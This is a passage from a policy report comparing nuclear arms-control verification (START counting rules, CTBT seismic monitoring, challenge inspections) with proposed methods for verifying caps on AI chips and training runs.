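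Manufacturers could also change what counts as one chip. A B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon in a single package, and Cerebras makes one processor from an entire silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into dozens of chips. A cap on the number of chips would encourage manufacturers to make each one as large as possible.

The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this by setting its cluster limit in H100-equivalents. Two standard servers with eight H100s each just fit within the limit of 16. One server with eight B200s counts as about 18, so it would have to be in a declared facility.

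### What an H100-equivalent measures

Counting H100-equivalents is more like counting tons of throw-weight than counting launchers, because it measures what the hardware can do. But chips differ in several ways, so the number of H100-equivalents a chip counts as depends on which difference the parties choose to measure. The next table uses Nvidia's specifications to express four chips as multiples of an H100. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China under American export controls.

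| Chip | Speed, 16-bit | Highest speed at any precision | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The B200 has two very different speeds because it can work with 4-bit numbers and the H100 can't. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could have about 44,000 B200s by the 16-bit measure but only 22,000 by the other. American export rules contain a workable answer. Since 2023, they have rated chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies speed by the number of bits:

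H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

B200: 2,250 × 16 = 4,500 × 8 = 9,000 × 4 = 36,000

where the speeds are in trillions of operations a second. The rating is the same whichever precision the owner uses, and a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s. This treats a 4-bit operation as worth a quarter of a 16-bit one, which is a convention. If developers learn to train equally good models with 4-bit numbers, the rating will undercount newer chips.

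Memory is harder to account for. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each token, so memory bandwidth, the speed of that reading, often limits how much text it can generate. If a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents counted only arithmetic speed, it would allow about 668,000 H20s. These would have eight times the memory bandwidth of 100,000 H100s and could generate up to eight times as much text in memory-limited work. They would also cost more and use more electricity, but a state at its ceiling might accept that. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on generated text, so the extra capacity could help to train models as well as run them.

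Negotiators could count each chip by the highest of its ratios. An H20 would then count as 1.2, and the cap would allow about 84,000 of them. Negotiators could instead set a second ceiling on total memory bandwidth, much as START I limited both warheads and throw-weight. They could keep a discount for chips that train models slowly, for the same reason START I favored bombers, but the H20 example suggests owners would exploit it.

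The American export controls of October 2022 applied to chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia got around them with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections, and sold it legally in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on 2,048 of them. The US government dropped the connection test a year after introducing the controls. A national ceiling can probably ignore connections, since an owner can change the cables and switches between servers after an inspection, but a limit on single clusters must take them into account because they determine which chips belong to the same cluster.

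### Idle, old, broken and consumer chips

SALT II counted weapons that were in storage, under repair or mothballed, because they could be brought back into use. A hardware cap should count idle chips for the same reason, especially since an owner can install a stored chip much faster than a navy can return a submarine to service.

Old chips could count at their own lower rating, so an A100 would be 0.3 of an H100-equivalent. SALT II simply exempted 177 old, partly dismantled American launchers. Exempting all chips from before a certain date would be riskier, because it would leave a large stock outside the ceiling, and three working A100s can do about as much arithmetic as one H100.

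Inspectors would constantly have to account for broken chips. Meta reported 220 interruptions from faults in the chips or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. If every fault had ruined a chip, the loss would have been about 9% a year. Many such chips return to service, so the true loss is lower. But even a rate of 3% would let the owner of a million chips write off 30,000 a year, and a state could use false write-offs to build a secret cluster. The START I rule for silos would work here. A chip would count until inspectors had seen it destroyed, which would be easier than destroying a silo because chips are easy to crush.

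A chip disabled only by software should still be counted. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards with a built-in limit on cryptocurrency mining, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. If a state relied on such a lock, the other side could raise the same objection Russia raised to the converted US Trident launchers, with a stronger case. A treaty could avoid the dispute by removing chips from the count only when they have been disabled by a method both sides agree is irreversible.

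Consumer graphics cards are the closest parallel to aircraft that might or might not be bombers. They can be used to train large models, though their smaller memory and slower connections make them awkward for it. An RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's 16-bit speed, so it takes about 96 of them to match the speed of 16 H100s. Counting every gaming computer in a country would be hopeless, but a treaty could count these cards only where somebody has gathered many of them.

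### Registers, serial numbers and location checks

To calculate a total from the rating for each chip type, the parties also need to know how many chips of each type exist. New START offers a good model for this count. Each missile had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, and the parties recorded its location in a shared database. The treaty did not limit the number of missiles outside launchers, but they had to stay at listed kinds of facility and could spend no more than 30 days in transit between them. It was a violation for a missile to be anywhere other than its listed location. The MIRI draft's register of chip clusters would work similarly.

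If chips had no serial numbers, inspectors would have to count them all at once, because a state could otherwise show the same 10,000 chips at one site on Monday and at another on Friday. Serial numbers let inspectors check the chips at one site against the list, and a single unlisted chip is enough to show a problem. The lists would be sensitive, but Baker points out that similar worries did not stop states from exchanging the locations of nuclear bases.

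The register has to start from a correct stock:

chips held = chips made + imports − exports − chips destroyed

To count new chips, governments could station monitors at the few factories that make advanced ones, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. Scher and colleagues rely on there being so few of these factories. To count chips already sold, governments would have to combine company records, customs data and intelligence, and the total would still contain errors. For a stock of a million H100-equivalents, a 5% error is 50,000, or half the capacity of the largest data center of mid-2024. Starting a register years before a cap would reduce the error, because old chips wear out and a growing share of the stock would have been registered at the factory.

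A printed serial number is easy to copy, but a secret key inside the chip is much harder to copy. Nvidia's H100 and later data center chips each contain one, and this makes a rough location check possible. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so

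distance in kilometers ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

A valid reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A slower reply shows much less, because congested networks also cause delay. Using several servers can narrow the area, often well enough to identify the country but not the building. An owner could defeat the check by extracting the chip's key, and a chip that never connects to a network gives no reply.

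Parts of this system existed before 2026. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that can help customers track the location of their chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that US senators introduced in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for exported AI chips. Both were meant for commercial management or export control, where the manufacturer and the US government are on the same side. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would have to trust keys and software made by the other's companies.

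In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report that some security features are already common in chips, but they expect that states could get around stronger checks until researchers solve several open problems. Chips without secure features might need to be replaced or monitored by separate devices. Even a perfect register of known data centers would not be enough, because verifiers would also have to rule out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips.

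### The best nuclear model

START I is the best model for counting chips. The parties would agree on a rating for each type of chip, based on the most it can do, and multiply that rating by the number of those chips in the register. New START's method of counting actual warheads suits chips badly, although it looks more precise. Moving a warhead onto a missile takes a crew and a crane, but an owner can change a chip's precision or task with software, so a count of what chips are doing would be out of date almost immediately.

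The START I approach overcounts the compute of owners who use their chips inefficiently, just as it overcounted the warheads on missiles that carried fewer than they had room for. China might object to this if its chips achieved a smaller share of their peak speed than American ones. The parties could adjust the ratings with data from joint measurements, as long as owners did not deliberately slow their chips.

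A treaty would also need a rule for chips that turn out to be faster than their rating. Under SALT II, one test could change the status of every missile of a type. If an engineer found a way to make every H100 10% faster than its specification, the same logic would raise the rating of all H100s, and a state at a ceiling of 100,000 H100s would have to scrap about 9,000. The treaty could give owners a year or so to comply, or keep the old rating for existing chips and accept that the ceiling now allowed more compute.

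## Detecting an undeclared event

A state breaking a test ban would not announce its test, so other states need a way to detect the explosion without its help. In early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet Union offered three inspections of suspicious events a year, while the United States wanted seven. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the Partial Test Ban left underground tests legal.

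### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions. This produces strong P waves, the sound-like waves that analysts also use to estimate yield. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S waves. These travel more slowly and shake the rock from side to side. A high ratio of P to S waves therefore suggests an explosion. Seismologists also estimate the depth of the event, because 20 kilometers down is too deep for anyone to have buried a bomb.

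The delay between the two kinds of wave shows how far away the event was. Through the upper crust, P waves travel at about 6 kilometers a second and S waves at about 3.5, so for a delay of t seconds

distance in kilometers = t ÷ (1/3.5 − 1/6) ≈ 8.4 × t

A delay of 30 seconds between the arrival of the P and S waves puts the event about 250 kilometers away, somewhere on a circle around the station. Circles from three stations cross at roughly one point. For more distant events, analysts use tables of travel times through the deep earth. Using several stations also helps identify the event. An earthquake sends strong P waves in some directions and weak ones in others, so from a single station it can look like an explosion.

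Seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear. The best evidence for that is radioactive xenon, a gas that forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep up through cracks in the rock. Monitoring stations extract it from the air, and analysts run weather models backward to estimate where it came from. They have only weeks to find it, because xenon-133, one of the most useful forms, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. A well-sealed test may also release too little to detect, and factories that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon.

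### The International Monitoring System

The CTBT provides for a worldwide network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories.

| Type of station | Number planned | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans, where it travels so far that a few stations are enough |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the atmosphere too low for people to hear |
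| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, at half of the stations, xenon |

The CTBTO, the organization in Vienna that runs the network, reports that 307 of the 337 facilities were certified and operating in February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions as small as about 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Analysts can find much smaller explosions at places where states have tested before. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate by two experts from the Livermore laboratory that recordings of old tests might let the network detect new ones of a few tons or less. The method is to compare a new recording, x, with an old one, y, reading by reading:

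r = Σxy ÷ √(Σx² × Σy²)

If the two have the same shape, r is close to 1, even when one signal is a thousand times weaker than the other.

North Korea has carried out all six confirmed nuclear tests since 1998, and CTBTO (2026) states that the network detected every one. Their magnitudes rose from 4.1 in 2006 to 6.1 in 2017. The first yielded less than a kiloton, yet more than 20 seismic stations recorded it, even though the network was far from complete. The network also detected xenon from two of the tests, in Canada two weeks after the 2006 test and in Japan 55 days after the 2013 test. Analysts could not firmly attribute any xenon to the other four.

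This record shows that the network is sensitive, but it is weaker evidence that the network would detect a test that a state tried to hide, because North Korea announced its tests and did not try to muffle them. Baker found no known major failure of the network as of 2023, but a test that nobody noticed would not be counted as a known failure.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists began designing this network 20 years before there was a treaty for it to verify. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. They proposed that national stations send data to international centers, which would combine the data and share the results with every government.

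The group then tested this in three large exercises. In 1984, stations in more than 30 countries sent short lists of measurements, such as arrival times and amplitudes, over the weather services' telecommunications network. In 1991 they sent complete recordings. In 1995 the group began running a system continuously, with a data center near Washington, and this became the prototype for the treaty's network. So when negotiators finished the CTBT in 1996, they could judge its seismic monitoring by a working example.

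Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, but thinks two decades would be too long for AI. He suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises. The tests would show what a monitoring system can detect, which secrets it reveals and how quickly it gives warning.

### Explosions in large cavities

A state could weaken the seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling. In an ordinary test, engineers pack the device tightly into the rock, and the shock melts and crushes the rock around it. In a cavity, the energy spreads through a large volume of gas before it reaches the walls. If the pressure on the walls is low enough, the rock springs back instead of breaking, and the seismic waves are much weaker.

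By a common rule of thumb, a cavity that muffles an explosion fully needs a radius in meters of about

20 × Y^(1/3) in hard rock, or 25 × Y^(1/3) in salt

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The volume of the cavity is therefore proportional to the yield.

The best evidence on how well a cavity muffles an explosion comes from two American tests in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964 a 5.3-kiloton device left a cavity about 34 meters across. Two years later, engineers set off 0.38 kilotons inside it, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than they would have expected from a packed explosion of that size. In 1976 the Soviet Union tried a larger device, of roughly 8 to 10 kilotons, in a salt cavity that was too small to muffle it fully. Liang reports that 70 is still the highest factor on record, and that the National Research Council's committee expected only 20 to 40 in rock.

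Even a factor of 20 would make a 10-kiloton explosion look like one of 500 tons, the smallest that the network can reliably identify. But by the rule of thumb, a cavity for 10 kilotons in hard rock would be 86 meters across, and miners would have to remove about 900,000 tons of rock without attracting attention. The state would also have to prevent gas from leaking and predict how well the cavity would work. The committee thought the prediction alone would be technically difficult.

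According to Daley, opponents of a complete ban assumed that all this would go well for the cheater, while supporters stressed how much could go wrong. The supporters' case is stronger at yields of several kilotons, but the opponents' worry is reasonable at a few hundred tons. A 200-ton explosion needs a cavity only about 23 meters across, and even without muffling, that yield is below the network's worldwide detection threshold.

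American monitors are still working on better ways to detect muffled explosions. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the agency in charge of American warheads, set off chemical explosives and released tracer gases in a Nevada tunnel as part of this work (NNSA, 2026).

### The accusation against China

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a muffled nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, on June 22, 2020. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a study from the German research institute SWP, notes that American reports had voiced suspicions about secret Chinese and Russian tests since 2019. Liang describes the new charge as the first direct accusation that China had violated the CTBT. Thomas DiNanno, the American official who made it, also said that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

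The monitoring organization said the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On February 17 another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the event and a magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO then stated that the network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Their estimated locations are about 60 kilometers apart. Both events were far smaller than a 500-ton explosion, and the organization said it could not determine their cause from these data alone.

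The formula for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk gives a rough idea of what a magnitude of 2.75 means:

log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = −2.27

Y = 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons

If a cavity in rock had weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been roughly 110 to 220 tons. The formula comes from much larger explosions, so the estimate is approximate, but it makes the American account physically possible. The event could also have been a small natural earthquake, since more than a million with magnitudes between 2 and 3 occur worldwide each year.

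Yeaw argued that there was very little chance the event was anything but a single explosion. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, agreed that the ratio of the waves was consistent with one. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so Dando thought it could still have been natural. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) re-examined that day's recordings by the matching method described above and gave three possible explanations for the organization's first answer: the event was too small for the network, the data center missed it, or it never happened. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive. It found one earthquake of magnitude 4.1 in public databases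 for that day, about 200 kilometers from the site.

China called the charge a pretext for new American tests, which President Trump had announced the previous October. In May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported that the monitoring organization still could not substantiate the charge. The public evidence does not show that China tested a weapon. An on-site inspection might have produced better evidence, but states can't demand one until the treaty enters into force.

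### What a training run looks like from outside

Unlike an underground nuclear test, a training run produces no seismic signal. Outsiders can observe a data center's power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat, and they may learn who bought the chips, but none of this shows what the chips are computing. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the military.

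To find out whether a run had passed a cap, monitors would need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. Daley points out that a rival would also learn from this information how quickly the monitored country could mobilize its computing power and how its best laboratory organizes its work. This is much less of a problem with seismic monitoring, because the stations can be in other countries and their data reveal little about the bomb except its yield.

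Monitors do have more time to detect an AI training run than a nuclear explosion, because a frontier run takes 100,000 H100-equivalents several months. How much this helps depends on the cap, since the same chips would pass MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours.

### How small a site can others find?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the visible signs of a data center change with its size. The table combines those descriptions with Scher and colleagues' judgments of how easily others could find each site. The times, also from Scher and colleagues, assume that chips run at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

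| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What is visible | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | A very large power supply and much waste heat | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | About 10 megawatts, with cooling equipment unusually large for the building | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | About 1 megawatt, with coolers like those on hospitals and hotels | Unclear |
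| 100 | 4 months | About 100 kilowatts; fits in a 12-meter container | Perhaps quite difficult |

Cooling towers explain much of the drop in detectability between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space but often has cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, so a site that does stands out. Smaller sites can use ordinary air-cooled equipment.

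The evidence for the 10,000 figure is weak. It comes from one open-source project, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they would have to rule out many legitimate sites. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories use electricity as steadily as data centers do, and the world may have 10,000 to 30,000 data centers that draw more than 100 kilowatts.

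These estimates apply to owners who are not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state that tried might be able to conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Remote sensing therefore suits a high cap much better than a low one. A frontier run would take years on 10,000 H100-equivalents, so anyone trying to break a cap at that level within a few months would need a site that is hard to miss. But 100 chips running for four months are enough to break MIRI's cap. Very small explosions are similarly hard to detect under a test ban.

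### Six layers instead of remote sensing

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to check on AI computing, which they call layers, and treat satellite images as a supplement. They focus on uses of thousands of chips over several months, which are larger than many of the runs MIRI would prohibit.

| Layer | How it works |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its work that verifiers can analyze without seeing its secrets |
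| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with what the owner declared |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Verifiers estimate the total computing done at a site, and repeat parts of the declared work to check that it is genuine |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies |
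| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts |

The layers are meant to fail for different reasons. If each had an even chance of catching a violation and all were independent, six layers would miss one violation in 64, and three would miss one in eight. The three technical layers still need research. The three that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal staff.

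Verifiers would have to account for nearly all the computation at a known site of 10,000 H100s to rule out a hidden run above MIRI's cap. At half their 8-bit peak, those chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If verifiers could not explain 5% of that, the missing 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to hide a run above the cap, but far too little to hide a frontier run.

Network taps and power meters have a more basic limitation, which is that verifiers can attach them only to chips they know about.

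### Why the inventory comes first

A weak signature is a bigger problem for a training cap than for a hardware cap. Chips exist for years, so verifiers can track them from the factory and look for them before, during and after a violation. A training run may end within days, and from outside it looks like any other heavy use of the same chips. In nuclear arms control, by contrast, tests were easier to detect than warheads, because seismic stations can pick up most tests from another continent, while a stored warhead gives almost no detectable sign.

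Scher and Thiergart recommend in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that verifiers track chips rather than search for data centers. They estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, probably too little for electricity use to reveal a secret site.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments tracked every new chip into a monitored building, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would be large. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Its researchers could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, but the data centers they had located held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for.

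A million chips would be enough for several frontier training runs a year, so a treaty that capped only training runs would still need a register of chips. By contrast, states can monitor a test ban without knowing how many warheads anyone has.

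## Routine inspections and challenge inspections

A chip register is only useful if somebody checks it against the chips. Nuclear treaties provide for two kinds of inspection by foreign inspectors. A routine inspection, which New START used, is a visit to a declared site under a quota or schedule and requires no suspicion of a violation. A challenge inspection, which the CTBT provides for, follows an accusation and may go to a site the host never declared.

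### A visit under New START

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, ten were for bases with missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for other sites, such as storage and repair facilities.

Under New START, the inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten inspectors was coming, but did not say which missile base they would visit. The team leader named the base within four hours of landing. The hosts then had one hour to stop moving anything at the base big enough to contain a missile, and 24 hours to get the inspectors there. When the inspectors arrived, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the team leader then chose one missile to check. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the hosts could cover the warheads to protect secrets,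 as long as the inspectors could still count them. Only the hosts could use cameras.

Because the hosts could not predict the choice, one missile told the inspectors something about all the others. Suppose a share s of the missiles carried more warheads than declared. The chance that n random checks would find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Random visits are good at catching violations large enough to matter militarily, but poor at catching small ones. If one missile in ten carried too many warheads, ten checks would have a 65% chance of finding one, and thirty checks over three years would have a 96% chance. If only one in a hundred did, ten checks would have less than a 10% chance.

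The United States and Russia used nearly every inspection New START allowed them. *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) records 18 by each side in 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) counts 328 in total, compared with 324 for nine years of full quotas. Inspections stopped in spring 2020 because of the pandemic. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access.

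The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* quotes the American assessment for 2024, which officials had to make without inspections. They were confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but thought it might at times have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number. Satellites and other intelligence could still rule out a large buildup, but could not replace a close count of warheads.

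### A challenge under the CTBT

A challenge inspection under the CTBT would start with a request from a member state. Under the treaty text in CTBTO (2023), the request must rest on data from the monitoring network or from a state's own technical means, such as satellites, so a defector's testimony would not be enough by itself. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain. The Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, must decide within 96 hours of the request. An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favor, so 22 members can block it by voting against it or abstaining. If the Council approves, the team arrives within six days of the request.

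The inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers and no more than 50 kilometers across. They would look for aftershocks, radioactive material and underground cavities or rubble. They must start with the least intrusive methods, and drilling needs a further vote. The search can last 60 days, and the Council can add up to 70 more. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that the member states would make the final judgment and that the treaty has no provision for calculating an explosion's yield.

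No state has used this procedure, because the treaty is not in force. Even if it had been in force, an inspection might not have settled the American accusation about June 2020. The estimated locations of the two seismic events are about 60 kilometers apart, so a single search area could not have contained both. The United States also made its accusation more than five years after the events, long after any radioactive xenon would have decayed.

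The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes a challenge inspection much easier to launch. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it, yet no member has ever demanded one. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, argues that states leave this right unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. Syria fits this explanation, since it had Russia's protection and no member demanded a challenge inspection even after investigators blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks. But patronage is probably only part of the reason, because an accuser also has to reveal some of its intelligence and is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

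### Three inspections or seven

In the 1963 dispute, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States demanded seven. Daley emphasizes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, given that inspectors could also spy, and that neither came from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the gap between the numbers was not the only reason the talks failed.

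Under either quota, inspectors could easily have missed a secret test. As a rough illustration, suppose seismologists could not identify 50 events in a year, one of which was a test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. If five of the 50 events were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 28% with three inspections and 55% with seven. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but even seven inspections would have worked mainly as a deterrent.

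The Partial Test Ban needed no inspections because it left underground tests legal. The CTBT later replaced the proposed annual quota of inspections with a vote on each request. Under the CTBT, a state may face any number of inspections, but only one at a time.

### Where inspections have failed

Baker compared the track records of verification systems in three kinds of nuclear agreement. In each kind, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure as of 2023. The comparison also includes the weaker systems that came before.

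| Kind of agreement | Strongest system | Its record | Weaker predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | IAEA inspections of declared sites, plus the right to visit others | Found signs of undeclared nuclear work in Iran | Inspections of declared sites only, which missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| US–Russian arsenals | Data exchanges and inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START | One allegation of a serious secret violation, a Russian missile that the United States said broke the INF Treaty | Satellites and other national means only, which left several ambiguous accusations |
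| Test bans | The CTBT's monitoring network | Detected all six North Korean tests | National sensors, which left the 1979 flash near the South Atlantic unexplained |

The IAEA's older safeguards system worked very well at declared sites. In about 50 years, no state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site it covered. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead, and Iraq came close to having a bomb in the early 1990s. Baker reports that the system's designers had apparently expected national intelligence agencies to find and report these facilities.

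After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated supplementary agreements called Additional Protocols, which let its inspectors request access to almost any location in a country and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. At three suspected sites in Iran, the samples contained uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The inspectors still depend mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

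The strong inspection systems have faced few serious attempts to cheat. Iran is the only known case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons under an Additional Protocol, and no party to the US–Russian treaties is widely thought to have tried to keep an arsenal far above the ceilings. This record may mean that inspections deterred cheating, or that few states wanted to cheat. The failures are more informative for AI, because a state that wanted to cheat would probably build an undeclared data center if inspectors only visited declared ones.

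### Access and secrets

Fear of espionage would be an obstacle to any right to inspect undeclared places. In SALT I, it led the Soviet Union to reject inspections altogether. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem helps explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarizes their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would expose cheating without revealing too much else.

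How easily states can find such a level depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are easy to see and to tell apart from other buildings, with biological weapons. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley puts AI data centers in between, because they are large industrial sites but mix permitted and prohibited work.

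Daley argues that in AI the need for access and the fear of exposure reinforce each other. A state that fears exposure restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves them less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the state's fear. AI could speed up this cycle, because an AI system that finds a prohibited run in monitoring data might also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. Rivals could store the data and learn more from it later with better systems.

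This is a real danger, but better analysis could also help inspectors reach the same confidence with less data. The outcome depends on whether the amount of data they need falls faster than the harm from each piece of data rises, and nobody has measured either. The nuclear record also shows a long trend in the other direction, with the superpowers accepting inspections after SALT I for intermediate-range missiles and then for long-range ones.

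The usual answer to fears of espionage is managed access, in which the hosts control how inspectors get the information they need. New START's warhead covers are an example. Under the CTBT, the accused state could restrict access to protect unrelated secrets, but would have to make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way. The inspectors' report would describe how much access they got. The treaty also discourages states from requesting inspections in order to spy, since a state that made an abusive request might have to pay the costs and lose the right to request inspections for a time. Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970, although the agency was assessing its own record.

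A more ambitious answer is a check that reveals only whether the state has complied. Daley calls this "filterability" and adds that the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected and kept. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides physically secure. The owner of a data center could divide the record of a declared run into, say, a million segments and commit to a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors would choose 100 segments at random, and one of these clusters would rerun the computation in each and report only whether the results matched.

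If the owner had falsified 5% of the segments, the chance of missing all of them would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

For a frontier run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the 100 segments would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about four days on 1,000 H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak. That amount of compute is manageable, but the method still needs research. Daley notes that recent work has reduced the leakage of secrets in six narrow verification tasks, which is far from showing that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. The check also cannot detect computation that the owner never declared.

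### Inspecting chips and inspecting training runs

Routine inspections suit a hardware cap because chips last and have serial numbers. An inspector could pick 300 serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips, then pick 300 chips at random in the building and look them up in the register. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, the first sample would have about a 95% chance of revealing it. The second would have the same chance of revealing unregistered chips if they made up 1% of the chips in the building. The sample size can stay the same whether the site holds 10,000 chips or a million.

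Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspecting large-scale AI development would be similar to or lower than those of non-proliferation inspections. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

An agreement on AI compute would need a stricter rule on moving objects than New START's, because a server with eight H100s fits in a van, while a base could not hide many missiles in an hour. START I allowed inspectors in some cases to patrol the edge of a site and check vehicles as they left. Inspectors looking for chips would have to start doing this before the owner knew which building they had chosen.

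A training cap depends more on challenge inspections, because inspectors have to determine whether a particular act took place. They might find very little, because a training run, unlike an underground nuclear explosion with its rubble and radioactive gas, leaves nothing on the chips for an inspector to find afterward. The owner can also move the weights and delete the records. Inspectors would need to arrive during the run or have access to records that the owner could not alter.

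The CTBT's inspection timetable would often be too slow to catch a training run in progress. A site with 10,000 H100s can exceed MIRI's cap in 28 hours, while inspectors would arrive up to six days after the request. The timetable would work much better against a frontier run that lasted several months. Daley calls for a rapid challenge process and escalating penalties, such as tighter inspections and the suspension of market access.

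The search area would also have to be smaller. An area of 1,000 square kilometers makes sense in a desert, but it is larger than New York City. The accuser in an AI case would probably have to name a building, and would need good intelligence to do so.

Hardware caps also need challenge inspections, to check for secret data centers, but the inspectors' job is easier than under a training cap. If they find 1,000 undeclared chips, that proves a violation, whatever the chips were used for. If the treaty capped only training, the chips would be legal, and the inspectors would still have to establish what the chips had computed.

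### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an anomaly in computing data should automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no state has to accuse another and no political vote is needed. Their June 2026 proposal came out of a two-day workshop at the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. A new international organization would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and data that companies volunteered. States could still request inspections, and the largest sites would also get routine visits.

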